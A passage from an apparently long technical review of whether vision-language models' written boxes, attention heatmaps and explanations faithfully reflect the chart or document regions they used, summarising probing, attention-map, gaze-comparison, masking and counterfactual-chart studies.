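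When a model boxed the wrong object, the box predicted from the model's internal state tended to be centred about a quarter of the way from the written box to the right object (a coefficient of 0.250, where 0 would mean no shift). The shift towards the nearest other object of the same kind was much smaller, at 0.064. So the model's internal state contained some information about the right object just before it wrote a box around the wrong one.

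Disagreement between the predicted and written boxes can be a warning that the written box is on the wrong object. It distinguished boxes on another object from boxes with other errors with an AUROC of 0.726, meaning that a randomly chosen box on another object had a 72.6% chance of showing more disagreement than a randomly chosen box with a different error. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.808 for distinguishing boxes on another object from correct boxes. The probability that the model assigned to its own coordinate tokens was a weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.67 for distinguishing wrong boxes of any kind from correct ones.

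The predicted box can help flag an error but is too inaccurate to correct it. In three of the models, it had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true region for 39% to 47% of items, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. Much of the signal for detecting errors also seems to come from the photograph and description, because the average disagreement in the other five models helped detect a model's errors about as well as its own disagreement did. Some apparent errors may also be due to faulty annotations. Among rechecked items from two other sets of photographs, about a third of the cases where the box was on another object involved faulty annotations.

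These tests show that a written box can differ from the model's internal state. But the models only had to locate objects, so the tests don't show which region a model would use to answer a question.

### Misstated data points on charts

Similar evidence exists for charts, although it concerns the values of data points rather than boxes. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B on synthetic scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes at whole-number positions. LLaMA-3.2 listed the points' coordinates with 91% accuracy on the simplest plots and 20% on more complex ones. LLaVA-OneVision also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 remained close to perfect.

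To find where the information was lost, Tartaglini and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to decode a point's position from the model's internal vectors. The probes recovered the positions from all three visual encoders with 100% accuracy on test images. Accuracy was lower inside the language models and dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder therefore held the correct coordinates even when the model wrote the wrong ones, and the researchers place the problem in the handoff from the encoder to the language model. They also caution that a probe can decode information that the model ignores, so successful decoding doesn't show that the model used the correct position.

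They also used activation patching on the encoders, copying the vectors at the data points from one plot's run into another's. In the first layer, this always changed the answer to that of the plot the vectors came from, as expected, because copying vectors there amounts to swapping the points in the picture. Patching worked less often in deeper layers, since information about the points had spread to other tokens. A tight box around a point would therefore cover only some of the tokens that affect the answer.

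Written coordinates do sometimes affect the answer. LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often listed the points' coordinates first, then used them to calculate a distance or a mean. When the researchers started the response with the true coordinates, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision answered substantially more questions correctly. In these cases the model seems to use the written coordinates to reach its answer, so an error in them can explain a wrong answer.

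The opposite happened when the researchers asked about overall patterns (correlations, clusters or outliers) in plots with 16 to 128 points. The models never listed coordinates on their own, and giving them the true coordinates made their answers worse. A list of coordinates would therefore probably be a poor account of how the models answer such questions.

### Quotes instead of coordinates

Ma and colleagues interpreted the many wrong citations on their CiteVQA benchmark as a lack of reliable grounding, meaning the ability to connect an answer to the right place in the document. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested whether the obstacle was having to write coordinates. The researchers gave six open-weight models 719 questions from the benchmark under two conditions. In one, the models wrote boxes.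 In the other, they quoted their evidence word for word, and separate software matched each quote to a paragraph, table or figure on a page and drew the box around it.

In the table, recall is the share of the necessary evidence that the boxes matched with an IoU of at least 0.5. The last two columns show how often a correct answer came without adequate evidence.

| Model | Recall, coordinates | Recall, quotes | Correct answers with inadequate evidence, coordinates | Correct answers with inadequate evidence, quotes |
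|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3% | 39.9% | 97.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.3% | 34.9% | 92.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0% | 25.9% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1% | 46.9% | 82.1% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3% | 29.9% | 95.9% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8% | 44.5% | 87.1% | 38.6% |

Answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models, so most of the difference lies in how they expressed their evidence. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B wrote a usable box in only a third of its responses. In many of the rest, it answered the question and then described the location in words, such as a page number or table name.

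Part of the improvement comes from the matching software, which draws boxes around whole elements. To measure this, the researchers moved each box in the coordinate condition to the best-fitting element on the page the model had cited. Recall rose only to between 5% and 23.5%, because many of the boxes the model wrote were on the wrong page or too far from the evidence for the adjustment to help.

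In another control, which is more important for faithfulness, Liu and colleagues left out the quotes and gave the software only the question and the model's answer. The software found between 32.5% and 42.8% of the necessary evidence, and for three of the six models it found more than it had with the quotes. They take this as further evidence that the models' language contains information about location. But the result also shows that software can often find the right region from a finished answer, without any information about how the model reached it. The software also assigns a region to every quote, including one that the model made up.

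Some VLMs can locate regions by writing coordinates. Liu and colleagues note that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68.9% recall on the benchmark this way, and they attribute the open models' failures to a lack of suitable training. Quotes are of limited use for charts, because a model can quote a figure's caption to produce a box around the whole figure, but it can't quote an unlabelled bar.

### Before or after the answer

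A box written after the answer can't have caused it but can still be informative, because the same internal state may have produced both. A box written before the answer could influence it, as the listed coordinates did on the scatter plots, or the model could rely on the image without using the box.

In experiments with verbal explanations, those given before the answer were less faithful than those given after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tested eight open-weight models on two sets of photographs. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph. They measured how much the removal shifted the probabilities of the possible answers and checked whether the model's explanations mentioned the object. If the explanations are faithful, models should mention an object more often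 when its removal has a large effect.

On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require general knowledge, the average correlation between the shift and the mention was 0.303 when the models answered first and explained afterwards, and 0.200 when they reasoned first. On SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether a photograph supports a statement, the correlations were 0.264 and 0.129, respectively. The correlation was higher for explanations given after the answer in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The difference was nearly as large when the researchers kept only the examples in which both orders led to the same answer on the original photograph.

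Part of this advantage may come from variation that the reasoning introduces. In a control with Qwen3.5-9B, the editor reproduced each photograph without removing anything. The answer probabilities still shifted by 0.079 on average when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.035 when it answered first. Shifts unrelated to the removed object would weaken the correlation, even if the reasoning mentioned the right things.

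The correlations are also modest in both orders. Models sometimes left out an object whose removal had a large effect and mentioned one whose removal had little. These explanations were verbal, so a model only had to mention the backpack. To give a box, it would also have had to write the right coordinates.

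## What do attention maps reveal about how a model reads a chart?

An attention heatmap shows how information moved between tokens, but the model may do little with that information. The heatmap can look like a more direct record of how the model read the chart because it doesn't depend on the model's ability to write coordinates or describe its evidence. On charts in particular, much of the evidence from attention consists of individual heatmaps that researchers interpreted by eye.

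### From attention weights to a heatmap

Dong and Crisan adapted attention-guided Grad-CAM, a method other researchers had developed for image classifiers. A classifier gives each category a score, so a heatmap can explain the score for a category such as "tiger". A VLM generates a sequence of tokens, so Dong and Crisan needed a single number to represent its output. They took the highest token score at each position in the sequence and added these scores to get a total, y.

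The software then calculates the gradient of y with respect to each attention weight. If the gradient is negative, meaning that more attention would lower y, the method replaces it with zero. For a question token q and an image patch p, the result is

importance(q, p) = sum over layers and heads of [attention from q to p × max(0, gradient of y with respect to that attention)]

Suppose one head gives a patch an attention weight of 0.3 with a gradient of 2, and a second head gives it 0.5 with a gradient of −1. The patch gets 0.6 from the first head and nothing from the second, even though the second attended to it more. The sum can cover one layer or several. The software arranges the patches' totals in a grid, rescales them, and lays them over the chart in colours from blue (unimportant) to red (important).

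Because y adds up scores from the whole sequence, it reflects the model's predictions in general, not just the number in its answer. A red patch on the map therefore doesn't mean that the patch made the model answer 40 instead of 35. The method also discards negative gradients, so a patch that lowered y doesn't appear on the map.

### Japan, Shanghai and Beijing

Dong and Crisan used the Mini-VLAT, a twelve-question version of a test of how well people read charts. They made heatmaps for four open models: ChartGemma (3 billion parameters, with extra training on chart questions), LLaVA-1.5-7B, and two sizes of Janus-Pro (1 and 7 billion). For comparison, they also measured the accuracy of two commercial models. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they answered each question ten times.

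Across the twelve questions, ChartGemma averaged 58% correct, the larger Janus-Pro model 41%, the smaller one 33%, and LLaVA-1.5 20%. The commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, averaged 78% and 93%. Dong and Crisan describe ChartGemma as nearly as good as the commercial models, which is generous given these averages.

The heatmaps differed most clearly on a bar chart of internet speeds, with the question "What is the average internet speed in Japan?" For the question words "speed" and "Japan", all four models' maps highlighted the same words on the chart. Only ChartGemma's map also marked Japan's bar, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. The other maps faintly marked the tops of the bars, with none standing out. LLaVA-1.5's answer appeared to come from general knowledge rather than the chart.

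In other cases, ChartGemma's map marked the right place, but the model still answered incorrectly. When asked which city had the most stations on a bubble chart of metro systems, the model answered Beijing, although the map gave the most weight to Shanghai, the correct answer. On a stacked bar chart, the map marked the part of Seoul's bar that showed the price of peanuts, but the model gave the wrong price.

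Dong and Crisan use such maps to sort errors. If a map marks the wrong bar, the model may have failed to find the data. If it marks the right one, the model may have misread the value or made a mistake calculating with it. This is useful for forming hypotheses, but it assumes that the map shows what the model used. The Shanghai map could also mean that the model attended to the right bubble and then produced "Beijing" for an unrelated reason.

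Dong and Crisan rely on the same assumption when they address memorization. The Mini-VLAT is public, so a model may have memorized its answers during training. They argue that the heatmaps would reveal this, because a model that remembered an answer would not mark the relevant part of the chart. But a model could attend to the right bar and still give a remembered number.

### Choosing which map to show

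The attention maps sometimes differed greatly between layers and between words. When ChartGemma was asked for Samsung's approximate share of the smartphone market, its layer 9 map for the word "approximate" highlighted the outline of the pie chart. In layer 11 the outline was no longer highlighted and text became more prominent, and by layer 13 the map highlighted Samsung's slice. The map for the question mark also highlighted the slice, possibly because the question mark comes near the end and can incorporate information from all the words before it.

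Small changes in wording also changed the attention map. When Dong and Crisan asked about a "decreasing" trend, the map marked the falling parts of the charts, but when they wrote "falling", it did not. Normalizing the attention weights with softmax produced concentrated marks, while sigmoid spread the marks over more of the chart.

Dong and Crisan mainly used softmax because it gave more focused results on charts. They found that layer 13 generally had the clearest link to the model's final answer, and they added layers together instead of multiplying them because the sums brought out more interesting features. These choices are reasonable for exploring a model, but they favour maps that look right to a person. With dozens of maps for a single question, one is likely to mark the right bar, so finding such a map is weak evidence that the model relied on that bar.

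They had to make a similar choice when comparing the maps with sketches in which people had marked how they read the same kinds of charts, and they picked one representative map for each comparison. ChartGemma's maps often covered the regions people marked, but people used the legend more consistently. Niu and colleagues' patching results suggest one possible reason. In the two models they studied, information from the legend had moved to the question words by the middle layers.

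ChartGemma wrongly answered a question about how much the price of oil rose from April to August. Dong and Crisan then added instructions to extract the April price, then the August price, and subtract. With these instructions, the attention map put more weight on both points, and the model answered correctly. One would expect this result if attending to the points helped, but it comes from a single question, and the new instructions could have changed the map and the answer separately.

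Dong and Crisan acknowledge that their observations are mostly qualitative and that interpreting the maps can be "more of an art than a science". Their study shows that a small model can connect a question to the right parts of a chart, but it doesn't measure how often the maps identify what determined the answer.

### Comparing attention with human gaze

Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) quantified the comparison between models and people in *ChartGaze*. They used an eye tracker to record where 32 students looked while answering yes/no questions about bar, line, area and pie charts. They collected 4,638 gaze maps for 1,620 charts. Each map shows how long a student looked at each part of the chart, with some blurring to account for the area the eye takes in.

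For the models, they averaged the attention from text tokens to image patches over all heads in the first 6 to 12 layers. Before any training on the new data, the correlation between these maps and human gaze was close to zero in all four models they tested, ranging from −0.08 to 0.10. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two maps rise and fall together perfectly.)

They then fine-tuned two versions of each model. One learned only from the correct answers, while the other also received a penalty for differences between its attention and the students' gaze. The penalty for each point was the squared difference multiplied by 1/(1.1 − g), where g is the amount of gaze at that point, from 0 to 1. Errors at the most-viewed points therefore counted eleven times as much as errors at points nobody looked at.

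| Model | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, answers and gaze | Gaze correlation, answers only | Gaze correlation, answers and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6% | 63.8% | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9% | 65.5% | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4% | 67.9% | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.5% | 72.7% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The gains in accuracy were small but statistically significant for every model except ChartGemma. Fine-tuning on yes/no questions also made InternVL2-8B worse at general chart questions. Its score on ChartQA, which tests these, fell from 83.3% to 50.3% after training on answers and to 53.1% after training on answers and gaze. Rewriting the training answers as full sentences raised these two scores to 77.3% and 79.9%, so gaze training still helped, but both scores remained below the original.

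A heatmap that resembles human gaze is plausible because it looks right to people, but it may not faithfully show how the model reads the chart. Here, the training directly rewarded that resemblance. It raised the correlation between ChartGemma's attention and human gaze from 0.09 to 0.44 but barely changed the model's accuracy.

A model's attention can become more human-like while its answers get worse. When Salamatian and colleagues doubled the blurring of the gaze maps, the correlation between TinyLLaVA's attention and human gaze rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the level it reached with no gaze training. They explain that the wider blur taught the model to attend to large areas, which raised the correlation without helping it find the relevant part. Accuracy was also lower when they applied the penalty to all of TinyLLaVA's layers (57.3%) than when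 they applied it to only the last ten (60.2%).

The researchers also tested whether the regions people looked at affected InternVL2-8B's answers. They masked either these regions or the rest of the chart.

| Training of InternVL2-8B | Accuracy, whole chart | Accuracy, viewed regions masked | Accuracy, other regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 65.4% | 60.1% | 62.9% |
| Answers and gaze | 67.9% | 59.9% | 63.7% |

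Salamatian and colleagues conclude that the gaze-trained model relies more on the regions people look at. Masking those regions lowered its accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the other version. But masking everything else also lowered its accuracy more (4.2 points compared with 2.5), so for both versions, masking the viewed regions had about twice the effect of masking the rest. The blurring results support their conclusion better. Blurring the viewed regions lowered the gaze-trained model's accuracy by 7.1 points and the other version's by 4.3, while blurring the rest lowered each by just over 1 point.

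In the version trained only on answers, attention had almost no correlation with human gaze, yet masking the regions people looked at reduced accuracy twice as much as masking the rest. The model seems to have depended on those regions more than one would infer from its attention map. The reason may be that the map averages early layers, where other studies find little attention to specific evidence.

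### Attention on the right region when the answer is wrong

Several studies compare models' attention when they answer correctly and when they answer incorrectly, although not on charts. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models from 2023, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, on 4,370 questions about text in photographs, such as the name on a sign.

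Some patches receive a lot of attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues divided the attention for each question by the attention for a generic instruction to describe the image. They then compared the region containing the answer with boxes of the same size across the image:

attention ratio = total relative attention in the correct region / average total in boxes of the same size

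A ratio above 1 means the correct region received more attention than a typical box. The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models, and it was similar whether or not the models answered correctly.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports the same pattern in newer models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, tested on images where people had marked the evidence. Early layers attended mainly to the question, and deeper layers concentrated on the marked evidence even when the answer was wrong. In one example, a model attended to the right place but wrongly connected the brand "logitech" with a "nano receiver". The study suggests that the two terms often appeared together in the model's training text.

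More recent models behave similarly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and two GLM models on pages of text rendered as images. In roughly the first half of their layers, the models attended to the evidence for the answer no more than to other text. From the middle layers onwards they attended to it much more, even when they answered incorrectly. The two GLM models attended to the evidence somewhat less when they were wrong, but still more than to the rest of the page.

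These maps can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, because a model can use the right region and misread it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, BLIP-2 answered "ama" when the word in the image was "moma". The error suggests that the model read the right word but missed part of it, in which case a highlight on that word would be faithful.

In other cases the model has the correct information but gives an answer that conflicts with it. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog. Five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the original images correctly. On the altered images they averaged 17% accuracy, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. An appendix reports that vision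 language models still answer incorrectly when they attend to the correct regions.

Vo and colleagues tested a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, on pictures of four-legged and five-legged animals to find out where the information was lost. A simple classifier could tell the two apart with 95% accuracy from the visual encoder's output and 89% from the last layer of the language model. The full model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every animal. The extra leg was therefore still detectable just before the model answered, but it had almost no effect on the answer.

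The background also influenced the commercial models' answers. When Vo and colleagues removed it from the altered images, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of answers matching the familiar version fell from 76% to 35%. A highlight on a shoe's four stripes would have shown the evidence for the correct answer but left out the background that made the models more likely to say three.

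These results limit what a well-placed heatmap can show. It is evidence that the model located the relevant information, which was then available to later computation. It doesn't establish that this information decided the answer. It also says little about whether the answer is right, because attention looks much the same on correct and incorrect answers. (The comparisons are mostly averages over many questions, so individual maps could still contain more useful warnings.)

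### What happens when the attended region is enlarged

Attention maps carry some causal information. In several experiments, changing the image according to the map improved the model's answers, which shouldn't happen if the map were unrelated to what the model needs.

Zhang and colleagues used attention to choose a region of the image, then gave the model an enlarged crop of that region along with the original image, without further training. The table shows accuracy with and without the crop. TextVQA contains photographs with text in them, V\* contains large photographs with small details, and DocVQA contains documents.

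| Model | TextVQA | V\* | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47.8% → 55.2% | 42.4% → 62.3% | 16.0% → 19.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 33.5% → 45.4% | 35.6% → 42.4% | 9.2% → 10.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 65.2% → 68.7% | 58.1% → 61.8% | not tested |

The photographs in V\* were so large that the researchers first divided them into blocks and computed a separate attention map for each one. LLaVA-1.5's gain of 20 points depended on this step, and without it accuracy reached only 47.6%. The gains were smaller for LLaVA-NeXT, which can already process more detailed images.

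Any enlarged crop could help a model by giving it more detail, but the crop's location also mattered when Zhang and colleagues compared their attention-based method with separate image-analysis tools. LLaVA-1.5 scored 55.2% on TextVQA when the crop was based on its own attention, and between 48.6% and 49.4% when it was based on the other tools.

*Seeing but Not Believing* darkened the parts of the image that received little attention to make the rest stand out. Across eight models and four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points, or 5.7 on average. Infographics are the closest of these to charts.

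For technical reasons, the study gave the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models images darkened according to Qwen2.5-VL's attention instead of their own. Their gains ranged from 3.6 to 11.1 points, compared with 4.6 to 6.5 for the four models that used their own attention. A map from one model can therefore help another, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from showing where the evidence is. Qwen's map can't be a record of how LLaVA-NeXT reached its original answer. The study also selected layers by checking which ones best matched evidence that people had marked in about 100 examples, so the method favoured localization accuracy.

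Zeng and colleagues measured how much emphasis could help if it were placed perfectly. For 1,000 questions about rendered pages, they redrew each page with the annotated evidence in letters 1.5 times as large. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The change corrected 219 answers, about a third of the original errors, and made 55 correct answers wrong. Because this experiment used the annotated evidence rather than the model's attention, it doesn't test the quality of the heatmap. Their full method enlarges words chosen using the model's own attention, and they report that it also improved accuracy across nine benchmarks.

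In all these experiments, the model answers a second time from a changed image. A better second answer shows that the attended region contained something useful, but the first answer may still have depended on something else. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* provides more direct evidence that a model needs the regions it attends to, because masking them reduced accuracy on V\* far more than masking random regions. But that result is an average over many questions about photographs, so it can't show what produced a particular answer about a chart.

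Zhang and colleagues found that cropping also helped less with counting and with relations between objects, which matter especially in chart questions. They expected this because the method enlarges only one region. A question about the difference between two bars may need both bars, the axis and the legend, and a crop that enlarges one bar can leave out the rest.

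## How can one test whether a highlighted region was used?

To find out whether a model used a highlighted region, experimenters have to change the figure and see what happens to the same model's answer. They can cover the region, usually with a black or grey rectangle, to test whether it is necessary, or hide everything else to test whether it is sufficient. They can also alter what the region shows, for example by making a bar taller. (With models that zoom in, they can also swap the crop during the reasoning.)

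Experimenters who remove or alter a region also need a control, in which they do the same to a region of the same size elsewhere.

### Comparing the highlight with other regions

Suppose a model answers 100 chart questions correctly and highlights a region each time. Masking the highlighted regions changes 30 of the answers, while masking random regions of the same size changes 25. Most of the 30 changes would probably have happened wherever the mask went, perhaps because a grey rectangle disrupts the model or because many masks cover part of an axis. Only the difference of 5 answers is evidence that the model used the highlighted regions, and with 100 questions a difference that small could easily be chance.

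In some experiments the control mask does almost no harm, which makes the result clearer. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions, mostly about small details in photographs, from V\* Bench and a similar benchmark, TreeBench. Accuracy was 37.0% with the evidence masked and 59.2% with an equally large region masked elsewhere. The control mask lowered accuracy by only about 1 point compared with the original images, so nearly all of the drop came from losing the evidence. The gap between the two masks was 28 points when the evidence covered less than 0.21% of the image and 14 points when it covered more than 2.4%. The experiment shows that the model needs the marked evidence, but because the regions came with the benchmarks, it doesn't test regions the model highlighted itself.

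In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models (2 to 3 billion parameters) to cite a box for every step of their reasoning. They then blacked out either the cited boxes or, as a control, boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. On CLEVRER, which contains computer-generated videos of colliding objects, masking the cited boxes changed 2.2 times as many correct answers as masking the control boxes. On NExT-QA, which contains everyday videos, it changed only 1.1 times as many. The cited boxes passed a check of their location on both datasets, but the answers on NExT-QA hardly depended on them.

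An object in a video can also appear in frames where the model didn't box it. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy found that masking the cited object in every frame changed 1.9 times as many answers as the matching control did. They conclude that a test should remove the object a model names as well as the region it highlights.

To test whether a model used a highlighted bar in a chart, masking another bar is a fairer control than masking a random rectangle. A random rectangle often lands on blank background, and covering that rarely changes an answer. A highlight on any bar would then beat the control, even if the model had used a different bar. A single control region can also be unusually important or unimportant by chance. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which uses this kind of test to train models, compares the proposed evidence with several separate regions of the same size. The evidence scores highly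 only if disturbing it weakens the answer more than disturbing the other regions does.

Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. If masking a bar lowers the probability of "38" from 95% to 55%, the model will probably still answer 38. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that open VLMs sometimes gave the same answer even though their internal support for it had weakened. Experimenters who can see output probabilities can measure the drop directly.

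Testing a model on the highlighted region alone raises different problems. *SciEGQA* (2025) compares how well models answer questions from a whole scientific document, from the page with the evidence, and from the cropped evidence alone. A model would do badly with a crop of a single bar that left out the axis, even if it had read that bar in the full figure. In another of the benchmark's tasks, models draw boxes and Qwen3.5-27B answers from all the resulting crops. This compares the boxes fairly, but one model's answer can't show whether another model used the box it drew.

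### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose a bar stands at 38 and also has "38" printed above it. Masking only the bar or only the label leaves the answer at 38, although the model must have used at least one of them if it read the chart at all. Masking both may change the answer, but we still couldn't tell which one the model used. When a chart has printed values, an unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the highlighted region.

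Even without a printed duplicate, a model may work out what is under the mask. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred individual labels and values in bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers. Some of these could still be inferred, such as a value that the axis also shows. When models gave an answer for these elements, they were correct 14% to 66% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. For elements that couldn't be inferred, the range was 5% to 14%.

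In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain its answer, use an image editor to change something the explanation mentions, and ask again. Their scoring allows for redundant evidence. A model that recognized a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still call it a car after the headlights are removed, but its new explanation must not mention the headlights. In one test, a model's explanation mentioned the strings of a racket. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again.

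Ding and colleagues edited images and checked whether six models' answers and explanations fitted the new versions, using 300 questions about everyday photographs, driving scenes and spatial relations. Both fitted after 44% of edits for Gemma3-27B, the lowest share, and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest. They treat a failure as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but a pass only as a lack of such evidence. The test concerns verbal explanations, but the same approach would work for a highlighted box, by editing what is inside it.

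### Redrawing a chart from code

Masking produces images that a model rarely sees otherwise. If a grey rectangle covers one bar, the model may change its answer because of the rectangle rather than because the bar is hidden. Photographs offer few alternatives, since removing an object cleanly requires an image editor that may alter other things too. Charts, however, are usually drawn by programs, so experimenters who have the program can change one number and redraw the chart, and the result looks like any other chart.

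The program also determines where every element is, which matters because automatic tools often fail to find chart elements. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) used an object detector to find the region that a question refers to and blurred that region, or altered the whole image if the detector found nothing. The detector found nothing for fewer than 3% of questions in two benchmarks of ordinary images, but for about 19% in HallusionBench, mostly on questions about reading charts.

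*Learning More from Less* (2026) shows how specific such edits can be. To create training examples, its researchers gave a model a chart's plotting code with a question and answer, and told it to change only the data that determine the answer, keeping all other data points, labels and colours the same. For a control, one can make a matching change elsewhere. In their study of bar charts, Niu and colleagues changed a bar that was irrelevant to the question, or swapped two irrelevant category labels or legend entries, so the correct answer stayed the same.

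The new value should be chosen carefully. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) paired charts with written reports that contradicted them, to see whether models would follow the chart or the report. Where possible, the conflicting value appeared nowhere in the chart, so a model couldn't arrive at it by misreading another bar. It also had to be plausible and keep the original unit and precision.

A good way to test a highlighted bar is to change its value and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Suppose the model answers 38 and highlights product B's bar for 2021. The experimenters redraw the chart with that bar and its label at 61, a value that no other bar has. If the model now answers 61, it can read the bar and its answer depends on what the bar shows. If it still answers 38, the answer probably did not come from the highlighted bar. As a control, the experimenters change a different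 bar in the original chart, and the answer should stay 38.

Redrawing can also help when a bar and its printed label give the same value. If the experimenters change only the label to 61 and leave the bar at 38, the model's answer shows which of the two it follows, which masking can't show. But the label and bar now disagree, and a model may process such a chart differently from a normal one.

### Chartographer

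Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, redrew a larger number of existing charts. A VLM extracts a chart's data and writes code to plot them. It then compares the redrawn chart with the original and corrects the code up to five times, and people review difficult cases. Software then creates ten counterfactual charts with new data and calculates the correct answer to the question for each.

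The study used 440 questions on 321 charts from three benchmarks: ChartQA (conventional charts), CharXiv (figures from scientific papers) and ChartMuseum (varied designs made by people). Jiang and colleagues also redrew each chart with its original data to check that redrawing alone didn't make the question harder. On ChartMuseum, the nine commercial models averaged 56.7% on the original charts, 57.1% on the redrawn ones, and 44.7% on the counterfactual charts, which contained new data. The drop therefore came from the new data and the demands of reading them.

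The table shows what happened when the data changed, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart. The commercial models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the six open models had up to 12 billion parameters.

| Charts | Models | New answer, correct | New answer, wrong | Old answer repeated, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Commercial | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
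| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| CharXiv | Commercial | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% |
| ChartMuseum | Commercial | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% |

On ChartQA, the commercial models almost never repeated the original chart's answer after the chart changed, so their answers clearly depended on the chart they were shown. Repeated answers were more common on the harder charts. For example, one ChartMuseum chart shows the ages at which people do various activities, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching TV as the "time waster" that lasts longest. Given a counterfactual version with a different correct answer, it again said watching TV, and its explanation fit the original chart better than the new one. A highlighted box around the TV band would have looked reasonable both times.

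Jiang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in explanations from three commercial models. A separate language model rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly each new explanation reused claims about the original chart. The ratings averaged 86 to 89 when the model repeated its old answer and 58 to 66 when it gave a new wrong answer. This fits the idea that models sometimes remember a published chart or its answer, although Jiang and colleagues caution that misreading or random variation could produce the same result. When they ran five GPT models on ChartMuseum twice more, 67% of the failures recurred in both runs.

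New wrong answers were more common than repeated ones in every row of the table. If a model misread the right mark, a highlight on that mark would still be faithful. In one counterfactual chart, a line peaked in a month that had no label on the axis, and several models picked a nearby labeled month.

Chartographer tests whether answers depend on the chart as a whole. The models it tested didn't highlight anything. A counterfactual chart can also change many values at once, so a correct answer about the new chart doesn't show which mark the model read. To test a highlight, experimenters would need to make a counterfactual chart that changes only the highlighted mark.

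### Models that are blind or misled

A changed answer is easiest to interpret if a model reports when it can't see the evidence. Oamen and colleagues tested whether eight models did this on 250 scientific charts. When they blurred a label that couldn't be inferred and asked about it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the problem 71% of the time, while no other model did so in more than 19% of cases. GPT-5.2 made up content for 96% of the blurred labels. In one chart, it replaced the blurred "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure.

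When a masking test hides the evidence a model needs, the model will usually still give a confident answer. Some of these answers will match the original by luck or inference, which makes the masked region look less important than it was. Recording only whether the answer changed also doesn't show whether the model read the chart differently or made the answer up.

Oamen and colleagues also rewrote captions to include two or three false claims about the figure, then asked the models to describe it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 followed the figure rather than the caption on 89% of the false claims. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, did so on only 5%. A highlight on the relevant bar would be misleading if the model had taken its claim from the caption. The models also had trouble with questions about elements that weren't in the figure, such as a benchmark line supposedly drawn at 20. On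 a scale where 1 means always rejecting the false premise, Gemini scored 0.88, GPT-5.2 0.77 and Phi-4 0.04. A model that accepts such a premise has no correct region to highlight.

Moll and colleagues (2026) used boxes and heatmaps as misleading cues. Whether a mark drawn by someone else changes a model's answer is a separate question from whether the model's own marks are faithful, but it affects how one should test them. Experimenters who leave a highlight visible on the image when they ask the question again may be measuring the model's response to the highlight itself.

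### Removing the whole figure

Before testing a particular region, experimenters can remove the whole figure. If the model gives the same answer without it, no region explains why the model gave that answer instead of another. The model may still have processed the figure when it was there, but it didn't need the figure to produce that answer.

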